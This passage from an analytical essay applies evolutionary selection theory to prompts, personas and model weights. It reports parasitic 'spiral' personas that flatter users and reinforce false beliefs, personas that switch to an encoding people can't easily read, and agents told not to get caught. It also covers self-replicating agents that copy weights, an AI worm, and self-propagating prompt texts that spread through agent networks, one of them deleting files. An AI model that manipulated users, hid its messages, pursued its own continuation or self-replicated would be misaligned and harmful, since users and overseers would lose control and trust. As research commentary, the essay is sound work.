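A prompt can spread without a shared scaffold, because people can copy it from one chat and paste it into another. Suppose a fundraiser at the charity writes a prompt that gets good thank-you letters from a chatbot, and posts it on a forum. A reader tries it, likes the result, changes the charity's name in the prompt and sends it to a colleague. People did all the copying, but the chatbot's replies affected it, since people mostly share prompts that have worked for them.

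Therefore, at each step, a prompt spreads only if a model responds to it in a way that someone wants and that person decides to share it. One post on a popular forum can put the prompt in front of thousands of people.

### A leaked prompt and a three-word prompt

Sydney was a persona of the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine in early 2023. It became famous for seeming sincere and for its odd attitude towards people, and within weeks Microsoft changed the service so users could no longer bring it out. By then the system prompt had leaked and Sydney's conversations had spread through blogs, social networks and newspapers. Later models learned from those conversations in training.

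In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) recreated the Sydney persona in 12 models, using the full leaked prompt and, separately, a prompt that read only "You are Sydney". The models then wrote animal fables about topics such as how humans and AI might live together.

Exact copies of the leaked prompt had different effects on different models. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the fables anyway. The leaked prompt can't bring back the original Sydney even on GPT-4, because the version Microsoft used is no longer available.

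The short prompt contains almost nothing about Sydney's character, so a model that responds to it has to get most of the character from its training data. The original Sydney had a habit of repeating nearly identical phrases, probably because of a technical fault in how Microsoft ran the model. Milička and Bednářová found the same habit in a fable that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote as Sydney, although newer models don't have the fault. They give an example but no count, so this is only weak evidence that the habit was inherited.

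### Spiral personas

In spring 2025, many ChatGPT users began to report that their AI had "awakened". In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) called these AI characters spiral personas because they wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness. Lopez traced most of them to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and found almost nothing like them before January 2025.

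A typical user posted an introduction on Reddit followed by a long statement from the persona. Posts about the user's earlier interests then tapered off, and the AI wrote more and more of the account's content. Users called the human-AI pair a "dyad".

Some of them posted texts meant to produce more personas. Lopez distinguishes "seeds", short prompts that bring out some kind of spiral persona, from "spores", collections of information that describe a particular persona so that it can continue in another chat or model. Most spores were for the user's own use, but some users distributed them widely.

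Users also pasted messages between their AIs so that two personas could talk. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update by Lopez, quotes one user: "We are being used as copy and paste bots." In one exchange, the personas switched to an encoding that people can't easily read. The users presumably didn't know what they were passing on, so their judgement no longer affected which messages they copied.

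Lopez thinks many users acted partly because the AI had made them feel important. A reader objected in the comments that people who believe an AI is sentient and in trouble may simply be trying to help it. The two explanations are compatible, and both depend largely on what the user believes about the text. Someone who took the same text for fiction would probably copy it less.

### How much of the spread was copying

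Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. The accounts are good evidence that many people posted similar material and that some deliberately shared seeds. They can't show how common the personas were, because the search could find only people who posted, and Lopez had few transcripts of their private chats. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) notes that nobody has yet measured the size of the apparent rise.

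It is also unclear how many of the personas came from seeds. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that they worked about half the time, but the test was informal and didn't compare them with other mystical prompts. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, users had often started with a seed. But by the time of CivAI's article, Lopez had concluded that the personas usually appeared spontaneously, and had seen GPT-4o produce spiral ideas without a seed. Some users were upset that strangers had the same "insights", and suspected theft.

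Similarity between two personas is weak evidence that one came from the other. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that the spiral personas and the researchers' own mind viruses shared themes such as consciousness and resonance. But those themes had appeared even in texts written without any selection, and nearly all the other models they tried as writers produced them too, with Llama 3.3 the main exception.

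The timing fits more than one explanation. Lopez puts the sharp rise at the start of April 2025 and mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. ChatGPT also began remembering past chats on 10 April, and OpenAI later acknowledged that an update that month had made the model too flattering and agreeable. A change that reached every user at once could produce a sudden wave of similar personas without anyone copying a prompt.

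A rough calculation shows how many people would have had to try each posted seed for seeds to spread by themselves. According to CivAI, about 30% of cases led to some kind of project, such as posting seeds or starting a forum. Suppose a seed works half the time and 30% of the people it works on post it again. About seven people would then have to try the seed from each post (1 / (0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 6.7) for the number of posts to hold steady. The real figure would be higher, because many projects didn't involve seeds. A post on a popular forum could reach that many people, but most posts don't.

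Texts about the personas can also reach later models through training data, as Sydney's did. Lopez reports that many of the long statements users posted were explicitly meant to do this. A small amount of text may be enough. Pollak and colleagues describe an eye disease that academics invented in 2024 and presented in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later told users that it was real.

### Prompt, persona or pair

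The text of a seed or spore is the clearest replicator in these cases. A pasted prompt normally matches its source exactly, and copies of an edited version include the edits. Some versions probably spread further because of their wording, since users tested seeds before posting them, but Lopez doesn't compare how often different seeds were copied. People do the copying, and the interactor is the conversation the prompt starts, because a user who tries a seed sees how the model responds before deciding whether to share it.

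The persona is a weaker candidate. Another of Lopez's readers compared seeds with prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the second protein could already take that shape. Similarly, a seed may only trigger a character the model could already produce. An experimenter could test this by adding a different, irrelevant detail to each of several seeds and checking which details turned up in the new personas. Spores come closer to copying a persona, because they describe a specific character.

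*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) defines a persona as a reusable specification or learned pattern of behaviour that many runs of a model can share. Two agents with the same persona can build up different memories, so a user who hopes a spore will bring back the same companion needs the memories to carry over as well as the character.

A persona and its user act as a unit in some respects. Pollak and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann's work on how believers come to feel that an invisible being is real. At first, believers have to imagine both sides of the conversation, and it can take months of practice before the other side seems to speak for itself. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately. In one case from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user wrote stories about cosmology with a chatbot and developed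 a deep relationship with it, based on a form of mysticism the user had created. Neither the model nor the user would have produced this alone.

But a pair made up of a user and a chat doesn't produce new pairs that inherit from both members. A stranger who pastes in a seed forms a pair with a new chat and brings none of the first user's history. The pair is therefore an interactor. It affects how much text gets written and posted, but only the text reaches the stranger.

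### Where to draw the boundary of an AI

The question of what people copy is separate from the question of what counts as one AI. Douglas and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Artificial Self* that one can draw the boundary of an AI's identity around the instance (a single running conversation), the weights, the persona, the lineage or the scaffolded system. Self-preservation and self-replication mean something different under each boundary.

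| Boundary | What self-preservation could look like | What self-replication could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Keeping the user engaged so that the conversation lasts | Unclear |
| Weights | Preventing the model's retirement | Getting the weights onto another computer |
| Persona | Getting the persona into training data | Bringing out the same character in other chats or models |
| Scaffolded system | Gaining more tools or a more capable model | Starting the whole set-up again somewhere else |

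The nearest equivalent for an instance may be a fork in Claude Code, which begins with its parent's whole conversation. The table omits the lineage because it is hard to say what a copy of one would be. If a lineage is a series of model versions, each new version continues it without creating a second one.

Where the boundaries of a system's identity are drawn may affect what it does. Yoshizawa and Kanai report that Douglas and colleagues could influence models' behaviour and self-descriptions by describing the models' identity in different ways. An agent that identifies as a persona might accept a change of model that another agent would regard as ending its existence.

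A boundary of identity doesn't have to coincide with a unit of selection. A persona might describe itself as the thing that survives while users copy only its prompt. Identity, as Yoshizawa and Kanai define it, also doesn't depend on origins. Two functional selves (organised sets of memories, beliefs and goals that guide an agent) are the same if their contents and the roles of those contents are similar enough. Two such selves could therefore arise independently and be the same self, though neither would be a copy of the other in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

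### Moving a persona to new weights

Users who tried to move a companion from GPT-4o to another model generally couldn't closely reproduce its character. The general type of character was easier to reproduce, and CivAI reports that spiral behaviour carried over to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude.

In 2026, researchers connected with *The Artificial Self* tested whether a persona could direct its own transfer if it had access to training. They first trained GPT-4o to support an "awakened" persona from Reddit, and called this model the "original". The original, speaking as the persona, specified what a successor should keep. They then trained an ordinary GPT-4o to match, and called the result the "offspring".

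The researchers first measured how much each model favoured the persona when not given its prompt. Each model rated seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to 2, and its score was the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08 and the offspring scored 1.38, higher than the original's 0.88. A Llama model trained on the same material scored 0.42, compared with 0.25 for one without that training, so the transfer to a different model was weak. Each figure comes from only four trials.

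The second measure was a recognition test. The original read 50 pairs of answers, each with one of its own and one from another model, and tried to pick its own. It had its own prompt throughout.

| Source of the other answer | How often the original chose its own |
|---|---|
| A second run of the original, with the prompt | 52% |
| Offspring, with the prompt | 58% |
| Offspring, without the prompt | 98% |
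| Ordinary GPT-4o, with the prompt | 22% |
| Trained Llama model, with the prompt | 52% |

With the prompt present, the original picked itself over its offspring in 29 of 50 trials, which is not distinguishable from chance. But 50 trials are too few to rule out a moderate difference, since a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 71% would fit the result.

The judge was also unreliable. It mistook ordinary GPT-4o's answers for its own 78% of the time, so an answer it accepts didn't necessarily come from a close copy. Under an earlier version of its instructions, it preferred the Llama model's answers in 74% of trials, apparently because they exaggerated the persona. The Llama result is also hard to interpret because an untrained Llama model might do just as well with the same prompt.

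Without the prompt, the offspring were easy to tell apart, and so was the original, which failed to pass as itself in 96% of trials. In this experiment, training had put a preference for the persona into the weights, but most of the recognisable manner still came from the prompt.

The persona also depended heavily on help. The researchers chose it, prepared a model that favoured it and ran the training, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, turned the persona's wishes into training material. The experiment shows that a persona can contribute to its own transfer when it has this help, but doesn't test whether a persona could obtain the help itself.

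### What the parasite comparison predicts

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user, intentionally or not, and leads the user to do things that spread such personas. Lopez thinks most spiral personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but also describes harmless and helpful cases.

Persona parasitology is an attempt to extend this comparison by using the biology of parasites to make predictions. It treats the persona as a symptom, and the parasite as a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people. On this view, a persona may be friendly, and even sincere, while the pattern behind it spreads in harmful ways. The harm depends on how the pattern spreads, so a persona's apparent good intentions are weak evidence of safety.

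A parasite that needs its host to stay active for a long time spreads less if it makes the host too ill, while one that spreads quickly can do more damage. Similarly, a persona that depends on one user for months should become milder, but a pattern that needs little from any one user could remain harmful. If selection is strong, spiral personas should split into distinct types suited to different routes, such as seeds, spores and training data.

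Selection should also preserve whatever helps prompts and personas spread. Requests for continuity, calls for AI rights and encouragement to share seeds should last, while decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols should drift or disappear. If companies or forums start to block the personas, versions that avoid detection should become more common, perhaps within months.

By the argument's own test, it would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still had much the same style and kinds of user in late 2026. Lopez later reported that about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting spiral material after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, but this figure doesn't show whether the remaining personas had diverged.

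Critics object that people and models can improve a persona's text deliberately. A user can ask a chatbot to rewrite a seed that no longer works and post a better one the same day, without any population of competing seeds. In that case, a new version that evades a filter would be the result of deliberate revision, and the third prediction could come true without any selection.

Supporters reply that foresight guides only part of the search. People long kept methods of preparing food because they worked, without knowing why they did. Users and models may likewise make many guesses about what will appeal to others, with the successful guesses surviving in copies. This is plausible, but it makes the comparison harder to test, since deliberate rewriting and selection can each produce a seed that spreads better. Records of who copied which version would help to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues'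 method for finding altered copies of agent skills could be a starting point, although seeds are short and many people may write similar ones independently.

The short time is another difficulty. GPT-4o was available for about 128 days between the surge at the start of April and its first withdrawal. If a seed took two weeks to pass from one user's post to the next, it could be copied about nine times in succession in that time. Selection is unlikely to produce complicated adaptations in nine rounds of copying among a small number of users, so any that appeared would more likely be someone's deliberate work.

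## Model weights

The same seed can bring out a persona on one model and nothing on another because their weights differ. Everything a model does with a prompt, a skill or an injected message depends on its weights. Computers can also copy weights exactly, even though the file may contain hundreds of billions of numbers. Weights therefore look like a better replicator than any text that models pass on, since a model may reword the text each time it passes it on.

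Exact copying is a limited advantage for weights as a unit of selection, because selection requires variation and exact copies are identical. New variants of a model appear only when someone changes the weights, usually by further training. People also make nearly all the copies, or set up the software that makes them. Agents don't transfer weights when they exchange text.

Many copies of a model's weights have no descendants. The developer of a closed model runs copies on many servers to meet demand and later deletes them. In Dawkins's terms, these copies are dead ends, because any later version starts from a master file that the developer keeps. Once a developer publishes the weights, any downloaded copy can become the ancestor of new models.

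### How one model gives rise to another

Developers have four main ways to make a new open-weight model from an existing one.

| Method | What the developer does | What the new model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the weights further on new examples | The old weights, many of them slightly changed |
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights to make the file smaller | An approximation of the old weights |
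| Adapter | Trains a small extra set of weights to go with the old ones | The old weights, unchanged |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | A selection or an average of the parents' weights |

The size of the replicator depends on how the weights are copied. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that the replicator is the "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make people more likely to copy a model, rather than the whole model. By Dawkins's reasoning, a pattern counts as a separate replicator only if copying sometimes separates it from the rest. Plain copying and fine-tuning keep all the weights together, so the full set is the replicator, like the genome of an asexual organism. An adapter is a better example of a small replicator, because people can copy its file separately and attach it to their own copy of the original model.

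*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares merging to sexual reproduction and finds that merging is much rarer than the other methods. The comparison is loose because chromosomes swap whole stretches of DNA, whereas a merge that averages two models produces weights that mostly match neither parent's, so a pattern of weights may not survive it.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

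Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of machine-learning models. Developers who upload a model there can record which model they made it from, and the researchers used these records to draw family trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants. Eighteen of these are its direct children, of which 13 are quantised versions and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Many trees are broad and shallow, with one popular model as the direct parent of most of the others, but some lines are nearly 40 generations long.

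The study measured inheritance by comparing the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. It treats this data as the model's DNA, but a developer can change the data without touching the weights. The study didn't compare the weights or how the models behave.

Models in the same family had more similar labels than models chosen at random. But fine-tunes of the same model resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, so they must tend to change in the same ways. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. If each fine-tune changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would share 90% of them with its parent but only about 81% with another fine-tune (0.9 × 0.9).

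The licence differed between parent and child in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0, sometimes against the terms of the original licence. The stated task changed in 23% of pairs. Fine-tunes also listed fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and their documentation was about half as long.

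Some of the similarity between siblings may come from shared tools. About 30% of the derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the software packages that developers use for fine-tuning. Two siblings might therefore match because the same program filled in their documentation, rather than because they inherited the text from their parent model.

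The researchers suggest that the trends reflect market pressure and the habits of open-source developers. Such pressure can change a population without selection among models. Suppose 100 models have a restrictive licence and 100 have a permissive one, and each has exactly one fine-tune. If 15 developers replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one and nobody does the reverse, 115 of the 200 fine-tunes will have a permissive licence, even though both kinds of parent had the same number of offspring. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber would call this change evolutionary but not selectional.

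To show selection, a study would have to find that certain traits lead people to copy a model more often. People copy some models far more than others. According to bturtel, the most popular language models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. bturtel also says that developers choose between models by size, speed and benchmark performance. That is plausible, but a famous developer's name or a high position in the site's rankings could also attract downloads, and the family trees don't separate these causes.

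Counting downloads can also give a different result from counting descendants. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, while the model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. A model that people download mainly to use can have a huge number of copies but few descendants.

### Market choice as selection

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and militaries will subject AI systems to natural selection. Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions, calling them variation, retention (Lewontin's heritability) and differential fitness.

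AI systems will vary because different groups want different things from them. Companies and armies will adapt general models to their own purposes, and Hendrycks adds that a varied group of AI systems tends to make better decisions than a single one. The Hugging Face data shows that this variation already exists.

AI systems meet the condition of retention because developers can copy or modify a model, and one system can imitate another or learn from data that another produced. According to Hendrycks, retention occurs even when a company trains a new model from scratch, because the company reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. This premise is also true, but it covers much more than weights, since a model trained from scratch inherits none of its predecessor's weights.

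On differential fitness, Hendrycks expects accurate, efficient and adaptable systems to spread more than others, along with systems that only appear useful to their users. Customers can cause this without copying any files themselves, because a developer runs more copies of a closed model when more people pay for it and may withdraw the model when they leave for a competitor.

Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows how something can keep spreading after a product fails. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft turned to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Users had chosen between whole browsers, so the browsers were the interactors. The technology was copied separately, and Microsoft now distributes it even though it competes with Google.

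The three premises support the conclusion that selection acts on AI systems. Hendrycks also concludes that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. In one of his scenarios, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. The agents told not to get caught have more options, so they will generally outperform the others, and competitors will have a reason to copy them.

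This step is weaker than the others because it assumes that the advantages of breaking the law outweigh the penalties. Hendrycks accepts that coordination between countries and companies could prevent this kind of competition, but thinks it would have to be unprecedented. The agents in the example also differ in their instructions, and both kinds could run on identical weights. Competition between them would then select among system prompts and leave the model unchanged.

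*Darwin's LLMs* applies the same three conditions directly to language models that people download and modify. The argument does concern weights in that setting, because a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and keeps most of its parent's traits.

### Whether breeding counts

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), objects that people breed AI systems as they breed dogs. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and regains its independence. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most roam freely. Dog breeders have selected strongly against aggression towards people, so long selection has not made dogs dangerous competitors of their owners.

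In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this to models, system prompts and users' prompts. Boudry calls the process domesticated evolution because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction in each case. Boudry also quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems struggling to survive. On this view, deceiving a user doesn't affect whether a deployed model is copied.

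Supporters of the selection argument can answer that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the choosing. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with domestic animals and plants because breeders' choices show clearly how selection works. The conditions also don't require an item to copy itself. As bturtel points out, viruses evolve quickly even though they can't reproduce without a host cell.

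In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction behind Boudry's objection. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. But their *Reply to Boudry* argues that breeding can also go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years with no knowledge of genetics.

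The reply refutes the claim that breeding isn't selection. But what selection favours still depends greatly on who chooses, and on that point Boudry has the stronger case. A breeder can reject a successful variant for reasons unrelated to how well it spreads. People can do the same with AI models, as long as they notice the trait they want to reject.

Boudry's point about deception seems too strong. A chatbot that misleads users into thinking it helped them may keep more customers than an honest one, and its developer may then run more copies and build the next version from the same weights. This is Hendrycks's case of a system that only appears useful. People still do the selecting, but without knowing everything they are choosing.

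The original developers of an open-weight model can't decide who will fine-tune it or for what purpose, but someone still chooses to download and run almost every copy. Boudry accepts that selection in the wild could eventually produce systems with drives of their own, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Whether models can copy themselves

Selection could escape human control more easily if models copied their own weights. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) counts self-replication as successful only when a running AI system creates a separate one with the same functions, without human help, and the new system stays running, so copying the weights file isn't enough.

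In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. Some of the 11 used models with only 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. More capable models generally did better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested some of their own models on similar tasks and judged the risk minimal.

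*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could copy an open-weight model to other test machines, where the new copies could continue the process. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported that a worm running on an open-weight model spread through an isolated test network.

These results show that neither a person nor ordinary software has to do the copying. They are weaker evidence of what would happen outside a laboratory. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that Air and colleagues used deliberately vulnerable machines, and that outside experts worried more about criminals using AI agents than about models spreading on their own.

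The term "self-replication" also covers two different cases in Air and colleagues' study. Some agents ran on Qwen, an open-weight model, and others ran on closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but both groups copied Qwen's weights. The closed models were like the enzyme in Spiegelman's mixture, which copied the RNA without making more of itself.

These results also don't show that selection produced the ability to self-copy. Developers trained the models to carry out long technical tasks, and copying a model is one such task. Müller and colleagues, who regard the results as alarming, write that self-copying "is not yet a consequence of evolution" but could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Selection among the copies would also require inherited differences between them, and exact copies have none.

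### Weights and the five tests

Weights pass the first test more clearly than anything else that spreads between AI systems. A copied file matches its source exactly, and two developers training models separately would never arrive at the same billions of numbers by chance. A quantised model only approximates the original, but it also gets its likeness from it. A successor trained from scratch fails the test as a copy of the old weights, even if it has the same name and manner.

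Weights also pass the second test. Fine-tuning changes them, and any model made from the fine-tuned version starts with those changes. But further training can overwrite an inherited trait. Models can also share a trait without one being a copy of the other, as in subliminal learning.

On the third test, there is good evidence that people copy some models more often than others, but weaker evidence that the weights are the reason. Capability surely matters, since few people would keep using a model that couldn't do their task. Price, licence, publicity and compatibility with existing software also matter, and none of them is part of the weights. Comparing models that behave differently but have the same developer, licence and price would give better evidence than download counts.

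The fourth test is easy to answer for nearly all models in use, because developers and users decide to copy the weights and ordinary software does the copying. In the 2026 experiments, agents copied the weights themselves. The "awakened" persona that specified its successor still needed researchers to run the training.

The interactor depends on who is choosing. A developer who needs a base model may compare several sets of weights in the same scaffold, and then the model is the interactor. A customer usually buys a finished product, so a good set of weights can fail because of a poor scaffold or a high price. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the worm's program reached every infected machine, but the model was copied to only some. The two were therefore separate replicators, although they formed a single interactor where they worked together. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*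 (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing the whole agentic system's ability to evolve, because tests of the model alone could miss this kind of arrangement.

### Weights as the host

When self-propagating text moves between agents, the text is the replicator, and each model is part of the host that accepts or rejects it. In the chain experiment, the action texts spread to new agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 without creating any new copies of Haiku's weights.

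Susceptibility is a trait of the host, much as disease resistance is a trait of the animal and not the microbe. The system prompt also affects susceptibility, as the warning in the chain experiment showed. But agents with the same weights are likely to have similar weaknesses, so a model's popularity can affect how far a text spreads.

Suppose each infected agent passes a text to three uninfected agents, and the text infects half of those that run model A and none of those that run model B. If 80% of agents run model A, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3, or 1.2, and the text tends to spread. If operators switch to model B until only 60% run model A, the number drops to 0.9 and the text eventually dies out, even though its wording hasn't changed.

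The operators may have switched for an unrelated reason, such as a lower price. In that case, the market would have selected among models, and the text would have lost most of its hosts as a side effect. If they instead switched because model A kept passing on the text, a model's tendency to pass it on would have affected how much both the text and the weights were copied. Model B would have become more popular because it resisted the text, leaving the text with fewer hosts.

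## Selection at one level or at several

A text and a model can become rarer together, as when operators abandon a model that keeps passing the text on. Selection may have acted on the text, the model, both or neither, because things also become common or rare through contagion alone, by luck, or because everyone who rewrites them makes the same changes.

### Spread without selection

Contagion requires only that hosts pass a text to new hosts, which pass it on again. Selection also requires inherited differences between versions that affect how often each is copied. If a thousand agents pass on a text word for word, it has spread widely without any selection among versions.

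Selection can also act on texts that are dying out. Suppose a network has 1,000 copies each of two versions. At each hop, each copy of the first version leads to an average of 0.9 new copies, and each copy of the second leads to 0.6. The fifth hop produces about 590 copies of the first version and 78 of the second. Both versions are disappearing, but the first version's share of the copies has risen from 50% to 88%.

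In small populations, a version can also become common by luck. Suppose ten hosts each carry a slightly different version, and all ten versions spread equally well. Some hosts will happen to infect two newcomers and others none, and after enough hops every surviving copy will descend from one of the ten. To show that a version became common because it spreads better, an experimenter has to test it against the original under the same conditions.

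### Twenty hops without a breeder

Papadopoulos and colleagues made such a comparison. Their automated search had worked like selective breeding, but in a separate test they ran the four action texts through 20 hops of 20 meetings each, and a version survived only if an agent carrying it infected a newcomer. Between hops, they wiped everything except the persona file, which left one file per agent to compare.

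All four texts reached the twentieth hop. Altered versions of the file-marking and file-deleting texts appeared but soon vanished, and most of the final copies were identical to the originals. Only part of the installation text survived. Copies of the cryptocurrency advertisement split into two groups, one that no longer resembled the original and one that stayed closer to it but gradually changed.

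The researchers then tested surviving versions in a single hop with 50 meetings. Some altered versions of the advertisement and the installation text infected more newcomers than the originals did. Even a modest advantage compounds over 20 hops. If one version infects 60% of newcomers and another 55%, the ratio of the first to the second grows by about 9% at every hop, and after 20 hops it is nearly six times what it was.

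This is the best evidence so far of selection among self-propagating texts, but it is limited. In 50 meetings, a version with a true rate of 55% could easily score anywhere from 41% to 69%, and someone who tests several versions is likely to find one that beats the original by luck. The researchers also call the set-up very artificial, since every text had to survive in the persona file.

The disappearance of altered versions is even weaker evidence. The changes may have made the texts spread less well, but most new variants in a small population die out even if they spread as well as the original. If one host in ten carries a new version that spreads exactly as well as the others, that version has only a one-in-ten chance of eventually replacing them.

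### Text that nobody designed

Researchers designed the four action texts to spread. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) looked for text that replicates without a designer. In their "monologue" runs, a small language model answered a text, then repeatedly received its own latest answer as the next input. They counted a text as self-replicating if it recurred word for word at least four times at regular intervals.

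A version of Qwen with 0.5 billion weights reached this point after a median of 13 steps, and TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion, after 21. Mistral, with 7 billion, took 191 steps on average. It often kept the same meaning but changed a word or two, such as "vital" for "essential". In the published examples, the two smaller models ended up producing polite offers of help.

In the "soup" runs, which involved several texts and models, the software repeatedly picked a text at random, gave it to a random model with another text as context, and replaced it with the model's answer. With Qwen and TinyDolphin, the texts converged until they differed by only about two characters, mostly spaces and line breaks. When the researchers added Mistral and started with texts in several languages, all the texts were soon in English. TinyDolphin answered in English regardless of the text's language, while Mistral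 replied in the language of the text.

Stenzel and colleagues connect their results with Dawkins's memes and write that some patterns became established through appeals to other agents to repeat them. The published examples don't support this, because an offer of help contains no such appeal. A monologue also has only one text at a time, so nothing competes with it. If a model gives much the same polite reply to many different messages, the similarity comes from the model and is a case of attraction in Sperber's sense. Researchers could help distinguish copying from attraction by changing one detail of a settled text and checking whether the next reply keeps the change.

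The soup comes closer to selection, because a text that draws similar answers from several models can crowd out others. But the switch to English didn't require English texts to have this advantage. The software picked texts in every language equally often, and TinyDolphin turned the ones it received into English.

Such attractors aren't limited to small models. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude 4 models, when left to talk to themselves, tended to drift towards the topics of consciousness and resonance. Recurring text can therefore arise without a designer, but the lack of a designer doesn't show that selection produced it.

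### An author who improves the text

Selection may also not be needed to explain why something works well if it had a designer, as critics of the parasite comparison argue about personas. Biologists rely on selection to explain why an eye or a wing works well because genetic mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs. An author can improve a text on purpose, so the text may work well without selection.

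One of the action texts came about largely in this way. The automated search, which kept a population of competing versions, failed to produce a file-deleting text that spread on Claude Haiku 4.5. A coding agent then succeeded by revising one text at a time in light of earlier results, so the text competed only with its own earlier drafts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agent ran on a more capable model than the one that wrote the versions in the search.

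If even this counts as selection because the agent tested each draft and kept what worked, then so does every kind of trial and error, including a novelist's. It is more useful to ask how much of the improvement came from the author's understanding and how much from sorting through many guesses. The original search combined the two. Its writing model received a full record of the best version's performance and instructions to correct the weaknesses, so each new version was an informed guess.

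The 20-hop runs also had authors in a sense, because the agents could understand the texts they altered. One surviving version of the advertisement included a section encouraging later agents to make their own changes. However, nobody was planning for the twentieth hop, so an agent's intentions can explain why a change appeared but not why that version outlasted others.

A version has to be produced before foresight or selection can keep it. When the researchers ran the search against agents whose system prompts included the short warning, it tested more than 150 texts in 15 rounds, and none spread beyond one hop on Haiku 4.5.

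Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, raises a similar doubt about human traditions. They may look well designed mainly because people are biased in what they pass on and how they change it, and less because of selection among traditions. Nettle uses an equation that separates these two effects.

### The Price equation

The equation is named after George Price, who published it in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

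change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in each parent, w is the number of copies the parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its copies, and E is the average over all parents.

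The first term of the Price equation is selection. The second, usually called transmission, contains everything else that changes the average, according to *Price's equation made clear*. The equation holds whichever term is larger.

The switch to English belongs in the second term, the transmission term. Suppose half the texts in a population are in English, every text leaves one successor, and models switch a fifth of the non-English texts to English. The share of English rises from 50% to 60%. The selection term is zero because all texts leave the same number of successors, and the transmission term is 0.1.

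*Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the equation to online communities and treats the second term, the transmission term, as random change, which is too narrow for text that people or models rewrite. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* points out that people often modify what they copy in a consistent direction, according to their own perceptions. An author's improvements also have a consistent direction, so they belong in the transmission term if they happen between one copy and the next.

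### A note that gains in both teams and loses overall

Lehtonen recounts in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* that Price also produced a version of his equation for populations divided into groups. It splits the selection term into between-group and within-group parts.

Suppose an organisation has two teams of ten agents. Eight agents in the first team have the river team's sign-off in their instruction files, but only two in the second do. Each month, the organisation sets up new agents by copying the files of existing ones, then retires the old agents. New agents therefore inherit either the sign-off or its absence. The numbers below are averages, so some include fractions of an agent.

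| | First team | Second team | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies left by each carrier | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.32 |
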